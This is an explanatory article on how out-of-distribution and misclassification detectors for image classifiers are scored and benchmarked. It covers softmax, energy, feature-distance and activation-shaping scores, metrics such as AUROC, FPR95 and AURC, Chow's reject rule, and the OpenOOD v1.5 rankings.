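# Out-of-distribution and misclassification detectors: how they are benchmarked and how well they support abstention

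## What a detector, a benchmark and an abstention policy are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "healthy" or "diseased" for a scan. By default it answers every time, even when the input is unreadable or shows something that is not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection and misclassification detection are two lines of research on when to distrust its answers. Both kinds of detector give each prediction a confidence score (score for short), a number that should be higher when the prediction deserves more trust. A system can then withhold its low-scoring predictions and pass those inputs to a person or to a slower procedure. Its abstention policy is the rule that decides when it withholds a prediction, together with what happens next.

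Researchers have proposed many scores, which they compare on benchmarks. A benchmark has a set of test inputs, a label that marks the cases where the score should be low, and a metric for how well the score agrees with the label. The label marks inputs that are out of distribution in out-of-distribution detection, and predictions that are wrong in misclassification detection. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from this difference.

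### One classifier, three awkward photographs

A neural network trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs computes two raw numbers for each new image, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits are 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, and the softmax values are 0.82 and 0.18. The classifier answers "cat" because that class has the larger softmax value. This larger value, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the simplest confidence score.

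A detector is a score with a threshold. If the softmax score for "cat" is 0.82, the system answers "cat" at a threshold of 0.8 but abstains at 0.9. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) write this as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g is 1 if the score reaches the threshold, in which case the system outputs f's prediction, and 0 otherwise, in which case it outputs "don't know". They point out that the score only has to rank predictions for this purpose, so a softmax score of 0.82 need not mean an 82% chance of being right, as long as predictions with higher scores are right more often than those with lower scores.

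*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) uses cats and dogs as example training classes and aeroplanes as the out-of-distribution images. Two more photographs extend the example to cover the main ways a prediction can go wrong.

Suppose first that a classifier mislabels a photograph of a small dog, curled up with its face hidden, as a cat. The photograph is hard to classify, but it is in-distribution (ID), meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The mistake is therefore an ID error.

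Now suppose someone shakes the camera while photographing a cat. The correct label is still "cat", but the training set had no images this blurred. This is a covariate shift, a change in the look or source of the inputs that doesn't change their correct labels. The classifier may well still label the photo correctly.

The aeroplane is different because the classifier has no label for it, so any label it assigns is wrong. A change that adds classes missing from the classifier's list is a new-class shift, which some authors call a semantic shift.

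The blurred cat and the aeroplane are both literally out-of-distribution (OOD), since neither comes from the training distribution. In most OOD benchmarks, though, the OOD images all show new classes. Researchers grade these images by difficulty. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD for this classifier because it is an unfamiliar animal in a familiar kind of picture, while a photograph of a house number is far-OOD.

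### Two labels for the same prediction

Jaeger and colleagues name the two labels a benchmark can use. The outlier label records whether the input is OOD, and the failure label records whether the prediction is wrong. Each is assigned regardless of the other, so there are four combinations.

| Image and answer | Is this input OOD? | Is this prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat, answer "cat" | No | No |
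| Curled-up dog, answer "cat" | No | Yes |
| Blurred cat, answer "cat" | Yes | No |
| Aeroplane, answer "dog" | Yes | Yes |

The labels agree on the sharp cat and the aeroplane, so a sensible score is high for one and low for the other. They conflict on the other two images. Under the outlier label, a detector should accept the curled-up dog and reject the blurred cat, but doing so lets through a wrong answer and discards a correct one.

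How often the conflict arises depends on the test set and the classifier. When all the OOD images show new classes, every prediction on them is wrong, so the blurred-cat row is empty and the two labels disagree only on ID errors, which can be numerous. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and it mislabelled about 29% of the test images. If that network were paired with a flawless OOD detector, one that accepts every CIFAR-100 image and nothing else, about 29% of the combined system's answers would still be wrong.

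The mismatch can also make a detector look worse than it is. If it flags the curled-up dog, an OOD benchmark counts this as a false alarm, even though abstaining was the right decision. Narasimhan and colleagues cite evidence that standard OOD detectors tend to reject misclassified ID inputs, so ignoring those inputs underestimates how well the detectors support abstention.

Covariate shift also has no clear boundary. Jaeger and colleagues include apes of breeds absent from the training data in their ape-and-bear example, and observe that whether these are outliers is highly subjective. The failure label is unambiguous once the correct class is known, but it is specific to one classifier. Retraining the network changes which predictions are wrong, but not which images show an aeroplane.

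### AUROC and FPR95

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that the score correctly ranks two items, one drawn at random from each of the two groups the detector should separate. An uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

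What AUROC measures depends on which two groups are being compared. For OOD detection, the groups are ID and OOD inputs, and *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) describes AUROC as the probability that an ID example gets a higher score than an OOD example. For misclassification detection, the groups are right and wrong predictions. Two papers can therefore both report an AUROC of 90% for the same score on the same network and have measured different things.

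AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. The usual metric for a single threshold is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and a score that cannot distinguish ID from OOD inputs gets about 95%, because it accepts both at the same rate.

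That recipe treats ID inputs as the positive class. Some papers instead treat OOD inputs as positive, choosing the threshold that flags 95% of them and reporting the share of ID inputs it also flags. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so, and proposed calling them FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD. Both versions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, treats anomalies as positive and counts flagged clean inputs as false alarms.

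The choice can matter a great deal. Imagine 100 ID and 100 OOD images, with 90 of the OOD images scoring below every ID image and the remaining 10 scoring above every ID image. A threshold that accepts 95 of the ID images also lets in those 10, so FPR95 with ID as positive is 10%. To catch 95 of the OOD images, the threshold has to rise above every ID image, and FPR95 with OOD as positive is 100%. The AUROC is 90% under both conventions. Real scores are seldom so lopsided, but a reader who compares FPR95 figures across papers should check the definition first. (The plain name usually means the version with ID as positive.)

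The best detector by AUROC is not always the best by FPR95 either. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best false-positive rate for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly, but not the ninth.

Neither metric accounts for how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system with an FPR95 of 10% receives 1,000 images, 10 of them OOD. It rejects 9 of the 10 OOD images, but also about 50 of the 990 ID images, because its threshold accepts only 95% of them. About five in six abstentions are therefore on ID images. Whether those abstentions are wasted depends on how many of the 50 images the classifier got wrong, which FPR95 does not measure.

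### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

Coverage is the share of inputs that an abstaining system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls these errors silent failures.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers selective risk. For the CIFAR-100 network above, with MSP as the score, Geifman and colleagues report a risk of about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when the system answers only the more confident half. The choice of score can matter as much as the threshold. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared MSP with a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. At 60% coverage,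 the error rate was 10% with MSP and above 20% with dropout. On CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10, the two scores performed nearly the same.

An example shows how the curve of risk against coverage works. A classifier makes ten predictions, and the score ranks them from most to least trusted. Eight are right, and the two errors are at ranks 4 and 10.

| Predictions answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
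|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 20% |

At half coverage the selective risk is 20%, the same as with no abstention, so withholding five answers has not made the remaining ones more reliable. Withholding the prediction at rank 5 as well raises the risk to 25%, because that prediction was correct. Withholding only the prediction at rank 10 cuts the risk from 20% to 11%, so the same score is useful at 90% coverage but not at 50%.

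To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers average the selective risk over all coverages. This average is called AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the foremost metric for selective classifiers. Here the ten risks average about 0.12. A score unrelated to correctness would average 0.20, the classifier's overall error rate. If the two errors were ranked last, at 9 and 10, the AURC would be about 0.03.

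AURC cannot reach zero if the classifier makes any errors, because full coverage includes them. The lowest possible value depends only on the classifier, and Geifman and colleagues put it at 0.048 for their CIFAR-100 network. They subtract it to get an "excess" AURC, which is about 0.09 in the ten-prediction example. Raw AURC therefore depends on both how often the classifier errs and how well the score ranks those errors, so a more accurate classifier can have a better AURC even if its score ranks errors less well.

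AURC also gives heavy weight to confident errors. The error at rank 4 counts in every average from the fourth onward and contributes about 0.11 of the total of 0.12, while the error at rank 10 contributes 0.01. Traub and colleagues think this weighting excessive and propose a variant, AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that are accepted errors. The heavier weight is arguably proper, since a confident error is the kind that an abstention policy will miss. On the same ten predictions, the AUROC for separating right from wrong is 69%, because the score correctly orders 11 of the 16 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction.

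### Chow's rule

None of these metrics sets the threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) distinguishes three ways to pose the problem of choosing one. The designer can set a penalty for abstaining and minimise the total penalty, cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or guarantee a level of coverage and minimise the selective risk. The penalty approach is the oldest. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and developed it further in 1970. Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

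Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c. If a wrong label costs £10 and a human check costs £2, dividing both by £10 gives a c of 0.2, and the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that estimating p precisely above the threshold is unnecessary, because probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so the system should always answer if c is greater than 0.5.

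Chow proved that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. Under Chow's rule, the selective risk never exceeds c, because each accepted prediction has at most that chance of being wrong. The 1970 paper also gives the tradeoff between errors and rejections. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would be right on four in five of the inputs just below it, so avoiding one more error means rejecting four more correct answers. This number rises as the designer lowers the error rate, and Chow remarked that excessive rejection is generally needed to remove the last errors. In his setting, a rejected character went to a second scan or to manual inspection, which took someone's time.

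He also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without checking which answers were wrong. If the calculated and observed error rates differ, the underlying probabilities are wrong.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability of the class given the input. Chow conceded that in most recognition tasks the designer does not fully know the underlying distributions, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. If c is 0.2 and a network reports 0.85 for images that it gets right only 70% of the time, the system will follow the rule and answer. The expected cost of answering is 0.3, whereas abstaining would have cost 0.2. Such overconfidence is common in softmax values, according to Becktor and colleagues. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving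 Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that with faulty probabilities Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Better estimates would help with the curled-up dog but would not be enough for the aeroplane, because Chow's derivation assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. The softmax values for "cat" and "dog" sum to one whatever the photograph shows, so a high value for "dog" means only that the image resembles a dog more than a cat. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the optimal rule for a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Their rule also depends on how likely the image is among the OOD inputs compared with the ID ones.

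## The softmax baseline of 2016 and the scores proposed to beat it

Most papers that propose a confidence score compare it with MSP, even though softmax values are often overconfident. The practice goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a general-purpose baseline that remains hard to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to detect both misclassified and OOD examples. Some later scores beat MSP at OOD detection in a way that can make them worse at detecting misclassifications.

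### The 2016 tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their language classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, sorted news stories and newsgroup posts by topic, and tagged words by part of speech. A speech recogniser identified the sounds in recordings of spoken English. The OOD inputs were examples from other datasets or from topics left out of training, random noise, and speech mixed with street or restaurant noise.

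The 2016 baseline paper reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, alongside AUROC. When errors are the positive class, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that the detector flags. An uninformative score has an AUPR about equal to the classifier's error rate.

| Test data | Error rate | AUROC, right against wrong | AUPR, errors as positive |
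|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% |
| Film reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 36% |

The MNIST row shows why the second metric is useful. MSP scores a random correct prediction above a random wrong one 97% of the time, but correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by almost 60 to 1, so many of the lowest-scoring predictions are still correct.

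On photographs of scenes, the AUROC for OOD detection was 95% with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% with the CIFAR-100 classifier. It was 75% on newsgroup topics left out of training, and only 61% when a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire was given weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as atypically close to the training distribution. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures include all ID test inputs or only the correctly classified ones. The base rates suggest the latter, because ID images make up 33% of the comparison with scenes for CIFAR-10 but 27% for CIFAR-100, where the classifier makes more errors. If so, the original OOD test left out misclassified ID inputs, which count as failures but not as outliers.

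Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading softmax values as probabilities. Their digit classifier had an average MSP of 91% on random noise, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 90%.

The 2016 paper also introduced a detector that outperformed the softmax baseline. It adds two parts to the classifier: a decoder that reconstructs the input, and a small network trained to tell clean training inputs from distorted ones. On a speech task with OOD recordings, mostly English speech with background noise, this raised average AUROC from 80% to 97%, although the test noises differed from those in training. Much of that gain is of little use for abstention, because the classifier was wrong almost as often on clean audio frames (29.7%) as on distorted ones (30.4%). A system that withheld its answers on distorted speech would lose about 70 correct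 answers for every 30 errors it avoided.

### Scores computed from the logits

Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes, uses all the softmax values instead of only the largest. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share, so low entropy means high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related score and found that its results correlated with those of MSP. Entropy and MSP both rely on the network spreading its probability across the classes when an input is difficult or unfamiliar.

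*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues that spread-out probability is a poor sign of unfamiliarity when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, several of them visually similar, and a classifier may divide its probability among these even for an ordinary image. The paper instead uses the maximum logit, taken before the softmax, assuming that familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. This raised the mean AUROC from 76% to 86% for a classifier of scene photographs, but by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap less.

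*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) computes the energy score by taking the exponential of each class's logit, adding them up and taking the logarithm of the sum. Energy itself has the opposite sign, so papers often call this score the negative energy. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the score is usually just above the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

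Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score on the training data, so a low score indicates a rare kind of input. This argument is incomplete because the usual training loss does not determine how high the score is on familiar inputs. Adding 5 to every logit raises the score by 5 but leaves the softmax values, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones.

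*TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing energy, because a network may give some classes larger logits regardless of the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with some of the next largest.

ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but changes its inputs. It first divides the logits by a temperature as high as 1,000, which flattens the softmax values. It then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the largest softmax value and runs the network again. The method assumes that this shift raises this value more for ID images than for OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and crops from other photographs as OOD data,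 ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the shift using 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. A deployed system would not have a sample of the OOD images it will receive. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that ranks about forty methods on unfamiliar images, warn that tuning on test samples gives overoptimistic results. They tune on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets.

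### Two inputs that the scores rank in opposite orders

For example, a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and rabbit) might give input A the logits (4, 1, 0) and input B the logits (8, 7, 1). The exponentials of A's logits are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. A's MSP is 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94, and its energy score is the natural logarithm of 58.3, or 4.07. B's scores are calculated the same way.

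| Score | Input A: (4, 1, 0) | Input B: (8, 7, 1) | Input with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.94 | 0.73 | A |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.27 | 0.59 | A |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 8 | B |
| Energy score | 4.07 | 8.31 | B |
| MSP at temperature 1,000 | 0.33411 | 0.33422 | B |

This is because the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, as Liu and colleagues show. The difference is 4 − 4.07 for A and 8 − 8.31 for B. MSP therefore depends only on how far the top logit is above the others. The overall level of the logits, which is much higher for B, cancels out.

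That level can help with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose A is an aeroplane, with little evidence for any of the three animals but slightly more for "cat", and B is an animal that looks like both a cat and a dog. An OOD detector should give the aeroplane the lower score. The maximum logit and energy do this, but MSP does not. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

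Now suppose both inputs are ID. A is a cat in poor light, and B is the curled-up dog from the earlier example, which the classifier labels a cat by logits of 8 to 7. If the softmax values are accurate, the classifier has a 6% chance of being wrong on A and a 27% chance on B. A system that can refer only one of them to a person should refer B. It would do so using MSP, but using energy or the maximum logit it would refer A. Evidence for a competing class even raises the energy score, which is treated as higher confidence in the prediction. For example, if B's second logit dropped from 7 to 1, MSP would rise to almost 1, but the energy score would fall from 8.31 to 8.00.

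Similarity between known classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to keep out of an OOD score, therefore helps catch errors. The example shows only that the rankings can conflict. Benchmarks such as FD-Shifts, which ranks scores by the errors they catch, are needed to measure how often this happens in practice. SIRC, a later method, combines a softmax score with a second score to use both kinds of information.

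The last row of the table shows that ODIN's temperature has an effect even without the pixel changes. At a very high temperature, the largest softmax value depends almost entirely on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, which is 2.33 for A and 2.67 for B. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies attributed ODIN's success to this renewed dependence on the scale of the logits. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) states that temperature scaling does not affect the ranking of scores, but the row shows that it can. The statement is true only with two classes.

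### Scores computed from the features

An image network computes a feature vector just before the logits, a list of perhaps 512 or 2,048 numbers that describe the input. The final layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these numbers. Feature-based scores compare the input's vector with those of the training images, on the assumption that the vectors of OOD inputs are far from them.

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. They compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for the spread around the class means. For a new input with feature vector f, the squared distance to a class is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction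 where the standard deviation is 1, but 16 where it is 0.5. The confidence score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class.

This treats the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that features distributed this way would lead to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier does not imply that the features are distributed this way, and they say only that the features "might" be. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that the features failed a statistical test for normality.

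Lee and colleagues' full method added a pixel shift like ODIN's and combined distances from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, it caught 96% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. ODIN caught 87%, and the distance alone caught 55%.

Sun and colleagues use stored examples instead of Gaussians. They scale every feature vector to length one, keep the vectors of the training images, and measure the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The method doesn't require classes to have a particular shape, but it does require features in which each class is compact. On CIFAR-10 its average FPR95 was 29%, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance, although the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD test sets. The nearest-neighbour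 average fell to 11% with a network trained to give images of the same class similar features.

Neither distance accounts for the boundary between classes. Where the clusters for "cat" and "dog" overlap, an image can be close to many training images and still have a very uncertain label.

### Combining features and logits in ViM

A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 logits loses information in its final layer, since some changes to the feature vector leave every logit the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, recover part of it in four steps:

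1. They find the directions in which the training features vary most. Together these span the principal subspace.
2. For a new input, they remove the part of the feature vector that lies in this subspace and measure the length of what remains, called the residual.
3. They multiply the residual by a constant, chosen so that its average on training images equals the average maximum logit.
4. They treat the result as the logit of an extra "OOD" class and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score, so here a high value means low confidence.

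If input A's virtual logit rises from 3 to 6 while its three original logits stay the same, the probability of the extra class rises from 0.26 to 0.87. The method assumes that in-distribution features stay close to the principal subspace.

Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs exactly as the scaled residual minus the energy score does. When two inputs have equal residuals, ViM therefore orders them as energy does, and would again rank input B above input A.

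### Altering the activations with ReAct and ASH

ReAct and ASH change the network's activations and then usually compute the energy score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images produce unusually large activations in a few units of the second-to-last layer, which can inflate the logits. *ReAct* caps that layer's activations at a fixed limit, typically the 90th percentile of activations on ID data. With a limit of 1, activations of (0.4, 0.9, 6.0) become (0.4, 0.9, 1.0). The cap helps if the extreme values come mainly from OOD inputs.

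For a network trained on ImageNet, capping the activations reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58% to 31%. Predictions made from the capped activations were slightly less accurate, at 73.8% instead of 75.1%, but a system can classify with the original activations and use the capped ones only for the score. Sun and colleagues chose the 90% level using images of random noise, so they did not need samples from the OOD test sets.

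ASH removes small activations instead of capping large ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the lowest 60–95% of an input's activations to zero and tried three treatments for the rest. ASH-P leaves them unchanged. ASH-B sets them all to the same value, which preserves the original total. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*s*₁/*s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the totals before and after removal. For activations of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 3.0) with half removed, ASH-P gives (0, 0, 0.7, 3.0), ASH-B gives (0, 0, 2, 2), and ASH-S multiplies the remaining two activations by about 2.9.

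ASH is based on the premise that a large network's features contain far more detail than classification requires. Removing activations accounts for little of the improvement by itself. On the same ImageNet test, FPR95 was 50% with ASH-P, which only removes activations, and 23% with each of the other two variants. ASH needs no statistics from the training data because it sets the cut-off separately for each input.

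### Training a second network to predict errors

Corbière and colleagues designed ConfidNet for misclassification detection. They noted that MSP, the probability of the predicted class, is by definition the largest class probability, so it tends to be high even for errors. The probability that the network gives to the true class would be more informative. Input B has an MSP of 0.73, but if it is really a dog, its true-class probability is 0.27. The prediction is always right when the true-class probability is above 1/2 and always wrong when it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Between those values, the prediction may be right or wrong.

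The true class is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet estimates this probability. Corbière and colleagues freeze the trained classifier and feed its features into a small five-layer network. They train this network on the labelled training images to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability. They then also adjust a copy of the layers that compute the features, while the original classifier still makes the predictions.

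ConfidNet beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on every dataset tested, with the largest gains on small models and datasets. It learns what errors look like from the training images, so it has few examples to learn from when the classifier gets nearly all of them right. Its target, the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, is also undefined for an image of an aeroplane if the classifier has no aeroplane class.

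### Repeated passes and several networks

Monte Carlo dropout runs an input through one network repeatedly, while a deep ensemble runs it through several separately trained networks. Both methods can average the resulting softmax values and compute MSP or entropy from the average. They assume that the predictions will disagree more when the training data do not determine the answer.

Jaeger and colleagues use 50 dropout passes and compute three scores: the MSP of the averaged softmax, the entropy of that average, and the mean of the entropies of the separate passes. The two entropy scores can differ considerably because only the entropy of the average includes disagreement between passes. If one pass gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, while each pass alone has an entropy of 0.33.

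Corbière and colleagues doubt that entropy is well suited to catching errors, since a wrong prediction can be just as sharply peaked as a right one. Averaging over several passes or networks helps only if they do not all make the same confident mistake. Fifty passes take up to fifty times the computation of one, and an ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training.

### Training on outliers

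Outlier exposure trains the network on extra images that belong to none of the classes. The usual version teaches it to give every class the same probability on these images, so in a three-class problem the target MSP for an outlier is 1/3. The method relies on a detector trained on one collection of outliers also recognising others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that it can work for entirely new classes.

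Liu and colleagues adapted outlier exposure to the energy score. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with two penalties, one for ID images that score too low and one for outliers that score too high. They took the outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 33% to 3%, while ordinary outlier exposure reduced MSP's from 51% to 9%.

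Results like these depend on how much the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues require that the two sets share no classes. They acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that if a network is trained perfectly by Liu and colleagues' method, its energy score depends only on the probability that the input is ID rather than a training outlier. Two cat photographs that look nothing like those outliers would then have nearly the same energy score, even if one could easily pass for a dog. By the same theorem, the network's softmax values remain those of an ideal ordinary classifier, so MSP could still separate the two photographs.

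## OpenOOD: ranking forty methods on unfamiliar images

The papers that introduced ODIN, energy, ReAct and the other scores each used their own OOD images, so their figures are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers used OOD images with visible resizing artefacts, which make detection trivial. OpenOOD is a common benchmark meant to replace these separate tests. Its first version, from 2022, used mostly small images and a single training run per method. Version 1.5, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, adds ImageNet and covers 40 methods: post-hoc scores, ways of training the classifier, and ways of altering its training images.

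### The test sets

OpenOOD v1.5 has four ID datasets. ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class collection, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less computation.

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
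| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | The same three |

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by content. The near-OOD images show objects, as CIFAR does, and the far-OOD images show digits, patterns or scenery. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same larger pool of photographs, so a detector gets little help from differences in picture quality. ImageNet's classes are too varied to sort this way, so Zhang and colleagues put a set in the near group if existing detectors did badly on it. The near group consists of SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes outside ImageNet-1K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. Detectors' lower near-OOD results on ImageNet therefore partly reflect how the sets were chosen, and they don't show that similar classes cause the difficulty.

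The benchmark also tries to keep known classes out of the OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs that overlapped with CIFAR.

OpenOOD tunes methods with adjustable settings on separate validation images. The validation outliers are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for CIFAR and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. Their classes do not appear in the test sets, but other Tiny ImageNet images form a near-OOD test set for CIFAR, and other OpenImage-O images form a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. Tuning can therefore still fit a method to characteristics of one of the test collections, an advantage a deployed system would not have.

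On the three smaller datasets, OpenOOD evaluates each method over three training runs of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. On ImageNet-1K, all the post-hoc scores use one pre-trained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family.

### The 2024 rankings

The table gives AUROC in per cent for nine of the twenty post-hoc scores, with near-OOD results before the slash and far-OOD results after it. KNN is the nearest-neighbour distance.

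| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
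| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
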